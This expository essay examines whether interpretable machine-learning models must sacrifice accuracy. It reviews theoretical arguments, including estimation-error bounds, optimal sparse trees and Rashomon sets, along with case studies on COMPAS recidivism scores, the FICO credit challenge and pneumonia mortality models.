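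Rudin agrees that interpretable models can take a lot of work, since they require knowledge of the field and often a difficult computation. She also grants that a black box is much easier to use when the data are clean and complete, but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Crook and colleagues generally accept this but are less sure that time will always be enough. People can recognize a face or follow a sentence without being able to write down useful features for a computer, and some problems may involve hidden patterns too complex for a simple model. Rudin's Rashomon argument is that a large set of accurate models probably includes a simple one, but Crook and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee anyone can find that model in a reasonable time.

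DARPA had also considered how much human labor this kind of work takes. The funding announcement encouraged teams to avoid "a human-intensive knowledge engineering effort" and suggested that the evaluator might record the person-hours needed to train each model. If DARPA had published those hours alongside measures of performance and explainability, it would have had the data for a real version of PET+. The advice to avoid human-intensive effort also fit poorly with Rudin's approach, which depends on people spending time with the data.

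Crook and colleagues also suggest treating model development as a problem of minimizing regret, the difference between the total loss under a team's plan and under the best available plan. Suppose the bank has decided to use only rule lists, so wrong predictions are the only loss to count. It handles 1,000 applications a week, and its current method is right 75% of the time. If it adopts the first rule list after a week and stops there, it will make 10,960 errors in a year. If it waits for the better list, it will make 8,860. The best plan is to use the first list while the team works on the second, for a total of 8,660. The regret is therefore 2,300 errors for stopping early and 200 for waiting.

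The full version of their formula also gives weight to explainability, and the weights depend on the risks. They suggest that a court might care more about explainability and a hospital more about performance. Hammann and Wouters (2025) argue in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models* that explainability also becomes more important relative to accuracy when a task is more uncertain, because people then want to interact more with the model. They base this on work on estimating the costs of new products.

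But adding weighted scores requires a scale for each one, so the formula needs the units that Rudin complained were missing. Crook and colleagues do not supply them. Their figure, which they call "idealized", plots no data and has axes for performance and explainability that run from 0% to 100%. Nobody knows what 60% explainability would be, so the figure only looks more precise than the DARPA chart.

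PET+ is also difficult to refute unless researchers record how long they spend building their models. When a new model is both simpler and more accurate than its predecessors, a defender can say that it must have taken longer to build.

### A trade-off between metrics and a conflict between values

Measuring the curve properly would greatly weaken all of these objections. Fazelpour (2024) raises one in *Disciplining deliberation* that would still apply, because even a well-measured trade-off between two properties of a model does not establish that the values behind those properties conflict.

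Fazelpour accepts that a formal trade-off can exist. Requiring interpretability restricts the choice of models, and the best model in a restricted set can be no better than the best one overall. If the most accurate models are all uninterpretable, the requirement reduces accuracy. But it does not follow that a bank or hospital must choose between good decisions and understanding.

Metrics can be poor stand-ins for what people want. A hospital may want to find the patients who need the most care but train its model to predict their medical spending, because spending is easier to measure. In one well-known case, spending was a particularly unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. A model can get better at predicting spending without getting better at finding the sickest patients. Measures of interpretability can fail too. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions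 when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. If the tree was chosen to earn their trust, it sacrificed accuracy without achieving that.

Also, many models advise people instead of deciding alone. Fazelpour adapts an example from Donahue and colleagues in which two types of case are equally common. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| Who decides | First type | Second type | Average |
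|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.550 |
| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.600 |
| Expert with algorithm 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Expert with algorithm 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 |

On its own, algorithm 1 is more accurate than algorithm 2. But if a hospital gives each case to either the expert or the algorithm, whichever handles that type better, the team is more accurate with algorithm 2, because it is strong where the expert is weak.

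This example shows that the most accurate model is not always the best adviser, but its numbers would be the same if Algorithm 2 were completely opaque. Interpretability is relevant because the example assumes that someone knows which cases to give to whom. An expert who understands a model may be better at judging when to overrule it, so a less accurate but clearer model could lead to better decisions. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens. Fazelpour notes that some explanations have made experts rely more on a model even when it was wrong.

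An update can make a model more accurate overall but worse on the cases where its users had learned to trust it, so the decisions they make with it may suffer. Keeping the model's behavior predictable for its users can require giving up some accuracy. Fazelpour also cites Rudin's argument about iteration to suggest that a less accurate but readable model may lead to better predictions later.

Accuracy and explainability may still conflict. If a lender's model rejects applicants automatically, no expert works alongside it, and a loss of accuracy means more wrong decisions. Fazelpour acknowledges that difficult choices remain and that looking at the whole system reveals new ones.

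DARPA's evaluation plans were closer to Fazelpour's view than its chart was. Gunning and Aha wanted to test how well people performed a task with an explainable system and whether they trusted it appropriately. A technique's place on the chart would not predict either result, because the chart has no axis for how well a person and a model work together.

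## Mathematical arguments for and against a necessary cost

Gunning called the tension between performance and explainability "inherent". If it is, someone should be able to prove it without fitting a model, and one short proof comes close.

Suppose a bank considers every decision tree with up to 50 leaves and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on its old loans. It then repeats the search among trees with at most five leaves. The second search cannot end with fewer errors than the first, because the first search already included every tree in the second. In symbols, if H is the set of all models under consideration and H_I is the subset that people can interpret, then:

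lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

The most accurate interpretable model can be no more accurate than the most accurate model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all the models considered. This holds for any data and any definition of interpretability. Fazelpour calls any accuracy lost by restricting the choice to interpretable models the "price" of interpretability. This loss is never negative, but it may well be zero.

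The inequality also applies to only some of the comparisons in the DARPA chart, because it requires one set of models to contain the other. The set of random forests contains the set of decision trees, since a forest can consist of one tree. But support vector machines and decision trees draw different kinds of boundary, and neither set contains the other, so the inequality does not imply any order between them.

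### Accuracy on new cases

The bank cares about future applicants, and the model with the fewest errors on old loans may do worse on new ones. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) studied this case formally in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, which includes the DARPA chart in its opening figure. They assumed that someone had already marked each model as interpretable or not, without looking at the training data, and left the definition of interpretability open. They then asked what happens if the learner has to choose a model marked interpretable.

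They split a chosen model's error on new cases into two parts:

error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is how much worse the chosen model is than that one. It arises because the learner has only a limited sample and partly fits chance patterns in it.

Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't reduce the approximation error, by the same subset argument. But it often reduces the estimation error, because with fewer candidates there is less chance that a poor model looks good by luck. Here is an invented example:

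| Old loans | Models allowed | Approximation error | Estimation error | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 15% | 6% | 21% |
| 1,000 | Interpretable | 17% | 2% | 19% |
| 100,000 | All | 15% | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| 100,000 | Interpretable | 17% | 0.2% | 17.2% |

Requiring an interpretable model raises accuracy by two points with 1,000 loans but lowers it by 1.6 points with 100,000. The estimation errors in the table fall tenfold when the data grow a hundredfold because the standard bounds on them are proportional to √(C/m), where C measures the flexibility of the model class and m is the number of training cases.

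Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. This refutes the claim that interpretability must, as a matter of mathematics, reduce accuracy on new cases. It gives weaker support to the view that interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes. Interpretable models' advantage in estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, until only approximation error matters. Engineers can also get some of this advantage while keeping a black box, for instance by using fewer or shallower trees in a boosted model.

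The advantage may also be missing from the start if the outcome is almost perfectly predictable. When the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, the bound on its estimation error can shrink like C/m, much faster than √(C/m). With 10,000 training cases and ignoring constants, a large class with C = 100 then has a bound of 0.01. An interpretable class with C = 10 that contains no nearly perfect model has a bound of about 0.03, even though it is ten times less flexible.

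### A price for each leaf

The method that Rudin recommended in 2019 has a trade-off built into it. She suggested choosing the model f, from a family such as decision trees, that minimizes:

share of training cases that f gets wrong + λ × size of f

For a tree, the size can be the number of leaves. The number λ (lambda) is the minimum reduction in training error that justifies an extra leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must remove at least one percentage point of error.

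Suppose one tree has five leaves and an error of 20%, and another has 15 leaves and an error of 15%. At λ = 0.01, the small tree scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the large one scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Lower is better, so the small tree wins. The preference flips below λ = 0.005:

| λ | Five leaves, 20% error | 15 leaves, 15% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
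| 0.002 | 0.210 | 0.180 |

The data cannot determine the right λ, because it depends on how much the bank values a shorter tree. Trying many values of λ can also miss reasonable options. A ten-leaf tree with an error of 18.5% would be on the Pareto frontier, since it is smaller than the 15-leaf tree and more accurate than the five-leaf tree. But no value of λ gives it the lowest score, because it beats the five-leaf tree only when λ is below 0.003 and the 15-leaf tree only when λ is above 0.007.

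Rudin can use this objective without accepting that interpretability reduces accuracy on new cases. The objective's first term is training error, where larger trees have an automatic advantage. The penalty on size also limits how closely a tree can fit noise in the data.

### Why the best small tree is hard to find

Standard procedures such as CART do not minimize this objective. They choose one question at a time, which can produce a much worse tree. Suppose applicants default whenever exactly one of two unrelated conditions holds, and each condition holds for half of them. Splitting on either condition alone leaves two groups with 50% defaulters each, so CART measures no improvement from it and may start with an irrelevant question. A tree that uses both conditions has four leaves and makes no errors.

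Checking every tree would avoid this problem, but the number of trees grows very quickly with depth. With 20 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are about 760 million ways to fill in a tree three questions deep without repeating a question along any path. A computer that checked a million trees a second would finish in 13 minutes, but it would need about 168,000 years for trees four questions deep. Crook and colleagues point out that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

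Still, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable in practice. Once a solver has found the five-leaf tree with a score of 0.25, it can discard every tree with more than 25 leaves, because the size penalty alone would exceed 0.25. It can also discard any tree that has a leaf with fewer than 1% of the cases, since removing that leaf would save 0.01 in penalty and add less than that in errors. Rudin reports that CORELS, a program that finds optimal rule lists, used theorems to shrink the search and solved one criminal justice problem in under a minute. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) reports that solvers can now find accurate sparse trees (trees with few leaves) in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

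Dziugaite and colleagues describe a problem where requiring a readable answer provably makes learning harder. Suppose a borrower defaults exactly when they meet every condition on at least one of three lists, such as "missed a payment and has a low income". If the lists are short, the whole rule fits in a sentence. But an algorithm that must give its answer in this form cannot learn such rules efficiently unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (RP ≠ NP) is false.

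The problem becomes easy if the algorithm can give its answer in a different form. Any such formula is equivalent to a longer set of requirements, each of which demands at least one of three conditions, one from each list. The algorithm can start with every possible requirement and cross out those that some known defaulter fails to meet. If each list has ten conditions, the result includes 1,000 requirements, more than most people would want to read.

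The two forms can make identical predictions, so the readable one need not be any less accurate, but finding it takes more computing time. If time runs out before the search finishes, the bank may have to settle for a less accurate model. The easy method needs more data and works only if some formula of this kind fits the data perfectly, which is unlikely for real loans.

### The Rashomon set

Searching for a simple model can take a lot of computation, so it would help to know in advance whether a good one exists. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) tried to work this out from how many good models of any kind there are.

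They define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best. If F is the class, f* is the model in F with the lowest training error and θ (theta) is the margin, then:

Rashomon set = all f in F with error(f) ≤ error(f*) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. For a finite class, it is the fraction of models that are good. For a continuous class, such as linear models with real-valued weights, it is a ratio of volumes instead of counts.

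If the accuracies of the five invented loan models A to E are treated as training accuracies and θ is two percentage points, the Rashomon set contains B (84%), D (83%) and E (85%), so the ratio is 3/5. The set includes both B, which has nine rules, and E, which has 6,000.

Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The effect is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman used it to criticize statisticians who treated one well-fitting formula as a description of nature. Rudin uses it to dispute Breiman's belief that accuracy and simplicity conflict, arguing that a large set of accurate models probably includes an interpretable one. Her argument can hold even if nature is complex, provided that many different models fit the data well.

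### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova and colleagues prove several versions of this argument. The basic theorem is about a finite class of complex models, F₂, which contains a smaller class of simple ones, F₁. It assumes that the training cases are independent draws from one population, and that the true error of at least one simple model is within γ (gamma) of the best complex model's. True error means the error rate in the whole population. Let E* be the true error of the best complex model, T the lowest training error among the simple models, and n the number of training cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε:

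E* − √((ln|F₁| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n) ≤ T ≤ E* + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here |F₁| is the number of simple models. With 5,156 simple models, 10,000 training cases, a γ of one percentage point and ε = 0.01, T has to be between 2.6 points below E* and 2.5 points above it. The bank can therefore limit its search to the simple models and expect a training error close to the lowest population error that any complex model could achieve.

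But this theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is what people disagree about. The next theorem instead assumes that a large enough fraction of the complex models are good and that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones.

Even if good models are rare, a large set of simple models can still have a high chance of containing one. As a simplified example, suppose that 0.1% of all models are good and that 5,000 simple models behave like independent random draws. The probability that all 5,000 are bad is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the probability that at least one is good is about 99.3%.

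The theorem differs from this calculation in three ways. It draws the simple models without replacement, which slightly raises the chance of including a good one. If 100 of 100,000 complex models are good, 5,000 draws have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The theorem also allows for the risk of an unrepresentative training sample, so Semenova and colleagues need 5,156 simple models for a 99% guarantee. Finally, it defines "good" by true error, which nobody can observe directly.

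Both versions depend heavily on the assumption that simple models are drawn at random. In practice, simple models have a lot in common, so if one five-leaf tree fails because it can't represent some pattern, many others will fail for the same reason. If the 5,000 models came in 50 groups that succeed or fail together, the probability of finding a good one would drop from 99.3% to about 5%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random sample is artificial, but suggest that it may approximate how some classes of simple models are spread among complex ones.

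Another of their theorems, which does not involve random draws, assumes that every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its loss (a general measure of error). Under these assumptions, each of the non-overlapping neighborhoods that fit inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. A larger set fits more of these neighborhoods, so it is guaranteed to contain more simple models.

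The argument depends mainly on the assumption that complex models have simple ones close to them. The best complex model is always in the Rashomon set, so it too has a simple model close to it, and if the two are close enough, the simple one will be nearly as accurate even when the set is tiny. A large set still helps, because a simple model can then be further from the best complex one and still be nearly as accurate.

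### What the measurements showed

Semenova and colleagues tested these ideas on 38 classification datasets from a public repository, training five kinds of model on each: logistic regression, CART trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines. They could not measure the Rashomon ratio across all five kinds together, so they estimated it for decision trees of depth seven by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. They set θ to five percentage points.

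On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five techniques had training accuracies within about five points of one another and did about as well on new cases. The techniques also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios, so similar performance did not always mean a large ratio.

A range of five points is too wide to show that simpler models perform as well as complex ones. In the earlier example of the bank, models B and E differed by only one point. The experiment is better evidence that very large gaps in performance are uncommon when many models perform well.

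The measured ratios were also far below 0.1%, with a "large" one around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. At 10⁻³⁷ percent, a 99% chance of success would require more than 10³⁹ independently drawn simple models. The ratios are probably this small largely because of what they count. A full tree seven questions deep has 128 leaves, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to label them "default" or "repay", nearly all of them absurd. The ratios may be useful for comparing datasets, but they can't be used with the random-draw theorem to show that a good simple model exists.

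Semenova and colleagues also tracked the ratio as they increased the trees' maximum depth from one question to seven. Typically, the lowest training error fell at first while the ratio stayed about the same, then the error barely changed while the ratio dropped steeply. All 38 datasets showed this pattern or part of it. Beyond a certain depth, extra complexity added little accuracy even on the training data, where larger trees have the advantage.

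They suggest that practitioners run several standard techniques as an easy test, and consider searching for a simple model if all of them perform about equally well. The test gives only a hint, since similar results can also occur when the Rashomon ratio is small.

### Noisy outcomes

The 2019 theorems did not explain why so many datasets would have large Rashomon sets. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the cause is noise in the outcomes. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness or a new job.

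The argument starts with random errors in the labels. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 15%, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. The first model's measured error becomes 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%, and the second's becomes 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so the second model now falls within a four-point margin of the first. The noise also makes the error on individual predictions more variable. For the first model, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19, which makes it harder to tell from a limited sample which model is best.

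As a result, flexible models do worse on new cases than on the training data, and an analyst who checks for this will choose a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this step by adding noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out cases) to choose the depth of CART trees. The best depth fell as the noise increased, as did the best number of trees in gradient-boosted models.

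The last step is that good models make up a larger fraction of a simpler class. The researchers found this on 19 datasets, using trees and linear models, and proved it for trees under certain conditions. One condition is that in every leaf of every good tree, correct cases outnumber incorrect ones by at least θ times the size of the dataset. They consider this condition typical, but with θ at 5% it can hold only if no good tree has more than 20 leaves. Once the fraction of good models is large, they rely on the 2019 argument to suggest that an even simpler good model may exist.

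Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same class of models. When the researchers added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good trees that were four questions deep rose on average. They also derived a limit on how often two good models disagree. If the best model has an error of 2% and θ is one point, good models with different predictions disagree on at most about 8% of cases on average. If its error is 25%, the limit is about 40%. Noisy data therefore leave much more room for models to differ, although the models may not differ as much as the limit allows.

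This is a plausible explanation of why simple models often do well on data about people, but not a proof. The researchers acknowledge that most of the support for the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets comes from experiments, not tight bounds. Their argument also suggests only that noise favors simpler models, which may still be too complex to understand. For example, noise might reduce the best number of boosted trees from 500 to 100, which is still too many for a person to read.

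Noise from unpredictable outcomes reduces the better model's advantage in practice, while noise from clerical errors only makes that advantage look smaller. In the example above, if the noise is clerical, the first model is still five points better at predicting what actually happened, but the faulty records make it look only three points better.

In 2025, Rudin distinguished noisy problems, such as predicting crime or illness, from those where the input determines the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. She argues that noise produces many good models and so removes the conflict between accuracy and simplicity, provided that simple models can approximate complex ones well enough. She grants that the effect may be weaker without noise. This position is easier to defend than a claim about all of machine learning, and it fits the mathematics of estimation error, which can fall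 unusually fast for a flexible class of models if the class contains a nearly perfect one.

She also thinks that Breiman saw a trade-off partly because his idea of simplicity was too narrow. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending has to rise or fall steadily with age, while in a generalized additive model it can fall and then level off. Allowing more kinds of model to count as interpretable can only reduce the approximation error, so the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model depends on which kinds count.

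### Three replies to the Rashomon argument

A few months before the noise result was published, Crook and colleagues objected that Rashomon sets may not be large, that large ones may not contain simple models, and that people may be unable to find a simple model even if one exists.

The noise result partly addresses the worry about the size of Rashomon sets. It gives a reason to expect large sets where outcomes are hard to predict, as they are in much of criminal justice, lending and medicine. But this is still only an expectation, and the result gives little reason to expect large sets for problems with clean labels.

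Crook and colleagues write that Rudin has no rigorous argument that large sets contain simple models. This is too harsh, because the 2019 theorems provide one if simple models closely approximate complex ones. But Crook and colleagues are right that the argument doesn't cover every domain, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr themselves say that most of their conditions are hard to verify.

Meeting the approximation condition may also require a very large tree, which, as Crook and colleagues point out, may no longer be explainable. One of the standard results that Semenova and colleagues list concerns approximating a smooth function by dividing the space of inputs into pieces and giving each piece a constant value, as a tree does. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N to the power of −1/d, where N is the number of pieces and d the number of inputs. Halving that error takes twice as many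 pieces with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten. Real data may require far fewer pieces, but the theorem does not guarantee that the approximating model will be small.

Better software, not any of these theorems, addresses the objection about finding the model, at least for small models on tabular data. A program called TreeFARMS can list every good sparse tree for a dataset, so users can check whether any exist and choose among them. The problem remains hard in the worst case, and a solver can still fail with larger trees or more inputs.

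An exact search is useful even when it finds nothing good. If a solver proves that no ten-leaf tree comes within five points of the boosted trees on the training data, the bank knows that a poor search did not cause the gap, as it might have with CART.

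## High-stakes applications where simple models were tried

Researchers have tried simple models for several decisions where a wrong prediction can do serious harm. The best-known example is from American criminal courts, which use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial or on parole.

### Recidivism in Broward County, Florida

COMPAS is a risk score sold by equivant, formerly Northpointe. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of recidivism, meaning committing another crime. The company keeps the formula secret. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that authorities had used COMPAS to assess over a million offenders since 1998. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published records of people in Broward County who had received a score in 2013 or 2014, including whether they were charged with a new crime within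 two years. Outsiders could then use these records to check the score's predictions.

Angelino, Larus-Stone, Rudin and colleagues (2017) used 6,907 of these records in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* to compare COMPAS with CORELS, the program for finding optimal rule lists. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge, so predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

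A typical list from CORELS has three rules. It predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no new charge. (The version that Rudin reprinted in 2019 has 21 to 23 in the second rule.)

CORELS scores each rule list by its training error plus a penalty of half a percentage point per rule, and searches for the lowest score using branch and bound. It starts with an empty list and about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". It then branches by adding one condition at a time to make longer lists.

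The bound lets CORELS skip most of the possible rule lists. Each defendant gets the prediction of the first rule that fits, so later rules cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, for a score of 0.35. If two opening rules misclassify 35% of all defendants, every list that starts with them scores at least 0.36. CORELS can discard all of these lists, including 120 with three rules, 14,280 with four and about 1.7 million with five.

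Another shortcut uses defendants whose entries are identical. If four out of ten such people faced a new charge, any list must get at least four of the ten wrong, and CORELS can add these unavoidable errors to the bound. This shortcut saved the most work on the Broward data. When no lists remain to check, the program has proved that no list built from its set of conditions scores better on the training data than the best one it found.

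Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new charge. That difference is small compared with the variation among the ten tests, which had a standard deviation of nearly two points. Random forests, support vector machines and a form of boosting were not significantly more or less accurate either. When the researchers allowed only age and prior offenses, CORELS found the same two-rule list all ten times, with similar accuracy.

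Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College reported a similar result in 2018. They fitted a logistic regression to age and number of prior convictions, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). They also paid 400 people online, who had no special training, to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each and predict who would reoffend. These people were right 62% of the time.

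The result about untrained people depends on the conditions of the experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same numbers. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such feedback. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, people without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. (A model that predicted no violent crime by anyone would also score 89%.)

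The tie between the rule list and the more complex models also has weaknesses, one of which is that accuracy is a coarse measure. When Lin and colleagues gave their logistic regression ten extra facts about each offender in two other datasets, its accuracy barely changed but its AUC improved. The rule list can only sort defendants into two groups, and the comparison also reduced COMPAS's ten levels to two. The list's AUC is probably around 0.65, while equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* reports about 0.70 for COMPAS. A court that needs to rank defendants might prefer COMPAS.

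A more serious problem is that the random forests and other black boxes received only 13 yes-or-no columns, with age sorted into five bands. Much of a forest's usual advantage comes from fitting its own cut-offs, which it cannot do when they are already set. Every model that uses these columns is also subject to the unavoidable errors on identical defendants. The researchers also ran most of the rival methods on default settings. The experiment shows that a rule list can match a forest on coarse data, but a forest with exact ages and counts might have done better.

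The company objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their small model on the same sample. This is not a strong objection to the rule lists, because Angelino and colleagues tested them on held-out defendants. But those defendants also came from Broward County, so the rule lists had the advantage of local training over COMPAS, which was already in use elsewhere. The records may also be flawed, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year datasets.

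### Secrecy and typing errors

COMPAS cannot be placed on the DARPA chart because experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) summarizes its documentation, which describes the formula as a weighted sum of the defendant's current age, age at first arrest and a few subscales. Each subscale combines several questionnaire answers, for instance about work and education. The researchers found signs that the real formula uses a curve for age rather than a straight line, but it would still be a kind of additive model. Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if the company published the formula.

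COMPAS is therefore a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated. The rule list matched its accuracy, which suggests that courts gain little accuracy by buying a secret formula, but the chart does not cover secrecy. Only the comparison with random forests and other learned models tests the chart, and that comparison relies on the coarse data.

Accuracy aside, publishing a model makes its fairness easier to debate. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The rule lists did the same, although they used only age, sex and prior offenses. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), which could explain the pattern. People may still think the rules are unfair, but they can see which factors the rules use and how.

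Rudin also argues that mistakes are more likely in long questionnaires. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because most of the entries do not affect the risk score. The company says that the score has only six inputs and that the rest of the questionnaire assesses what help a defendant needs, but it may be counting each subscale as one input. The table of subscales in Rudin and colleagues lists 26 questionnaire items behind the general recidivism score, and the two ages bring the total to 28 entries.

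| Entries that affect the result | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 3 (the rule list) | 3% |
| 28 (COMPAS general score, by subscale items) | 25% |
| 130 (roughly the whole questionnaire) | 73% |

The 1% rate is also an assumption, and many mistakes would be too small to change a decision. But Rudin describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Officials have also miscalculated a simple public risk score with only nine factors, though a defendant's lawyer can check that score by hand.

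### Credit risk and the FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 loan applicants and challenged researchers to predict who would default and explain the predictions. Rudin writes that FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Her own team's paper on its entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says more mildly that FICO wanted an explainable model but did not necessarily ask for one that people could understand as a whole.

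The data had 23 columns, such as the number of recent credit inquiries and the months since the last missed payment. Rudin's team built what it called a two-layer additive risk model. The first layer has ten subscales, each of which adds up contributions from some of the columns to give a partial risk score. The second layer combines the ten scores into an overall risk of default. A rejected applicant could see which subscale counted most against them, and then which facts produced that score. The team also had to meet FICO's monotonicity constraints, under which an extra missed payment, for example, should never lower an applicant's predicted risk.

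According to Rudin, the model had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806. The best black boxes her team tried reached 73% and 0.80. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper on the model, gives an uncertainty of two percentage points for the accuracy, so it is safer to call the result a tie than a win. A version with only one layer did almost as well, at 73.6% and 0.805. The subscales therefore make the model easier to follow without reducing its accuracy.

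This case tests the chart more directly than COMPAS does, because it compared an interpretable model with boosted trees and neural networks. However, the team that wanted an interpretable model to succeed also chose and trained the black boxes, and another team might have got better performance from them.

One of the 23 columns is called "External Risk Estimate", which suggests that it is the output of another scoring model. If so, an applicant can learn from the additive model that their external estimate was poor, but not why. The column may also have made the task easier for simple models, since the other model would already have done some of the complicated work.

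The later paper says that the data seem to cover people whose risk is particularly hard to predict. Semenova and colleagues would expect many different models to perform about equally well on such a noisy problem. The gap could be larger across all of a lender's applicants.

### Pneumonia and the asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a rule-learning system trained on the same kind of data found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

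Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers knew how to correct a neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression for use on patients because the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

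Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. Unlike Rudin, they accept that accuracy and intelligibility often conflict. Their model is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. Each f is a curve for one input, and each g is a heat map for two inputs together. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% chance of dying. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else applied, a patient with both would have a total of −0.85, or a 30% chance of dying.

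A pairwise term is useful when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, the risk of death rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer cannot represent this, because the age curve adds the same amount for a given age whether or not the patient has cancer.

The training works roughly like this:

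1. Fit a very small decision tree that uses only one input, and add its predictions to that input's curve. Do the same for the other inputs in turn, with each tree correcting some of the remaining error, and repeat many times.
2. Check every pair of inputs for patterns that the curves have missed, and rank the pairs. The 46 inputs here make 1,035 pairs.
3. Add the highest-ranked pairs, using held-out cases to decide how many. The pneumonia model has ten.
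4. Repeat the training on 100 random samples of the patients and average the results. The variation among the samples shows roughly how uncertain each part of a curve is.

These models are essentially gradient-boosted trees, but each tree can use at most two inputs, so thousands of trees can be combined into 46 curves and ten heat maps that a doctor can look at.

Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also tried predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 inputs. The table gives the AUC of each method.

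| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions did slightly better than both black-box models on pneumonia and tied with boosted trees on readmission. The comparison leaves out the neural networks from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That would put them at around 0.86, level with the best additive model. Logistic regression, the simplest readable model, trailed boosted trees by 0.03 on readmission, a gap that the more flexible additive model closed.

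The readmission model may no longer be readable, since it has more than 4,000 terms and no doctor is going to study them all. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a particular patient's risk and reading the top few. Unlike a post-hoc approximation, this shows exactly how much those terms contribute, but it does not let anyone check the whole model for dangerous patterns.

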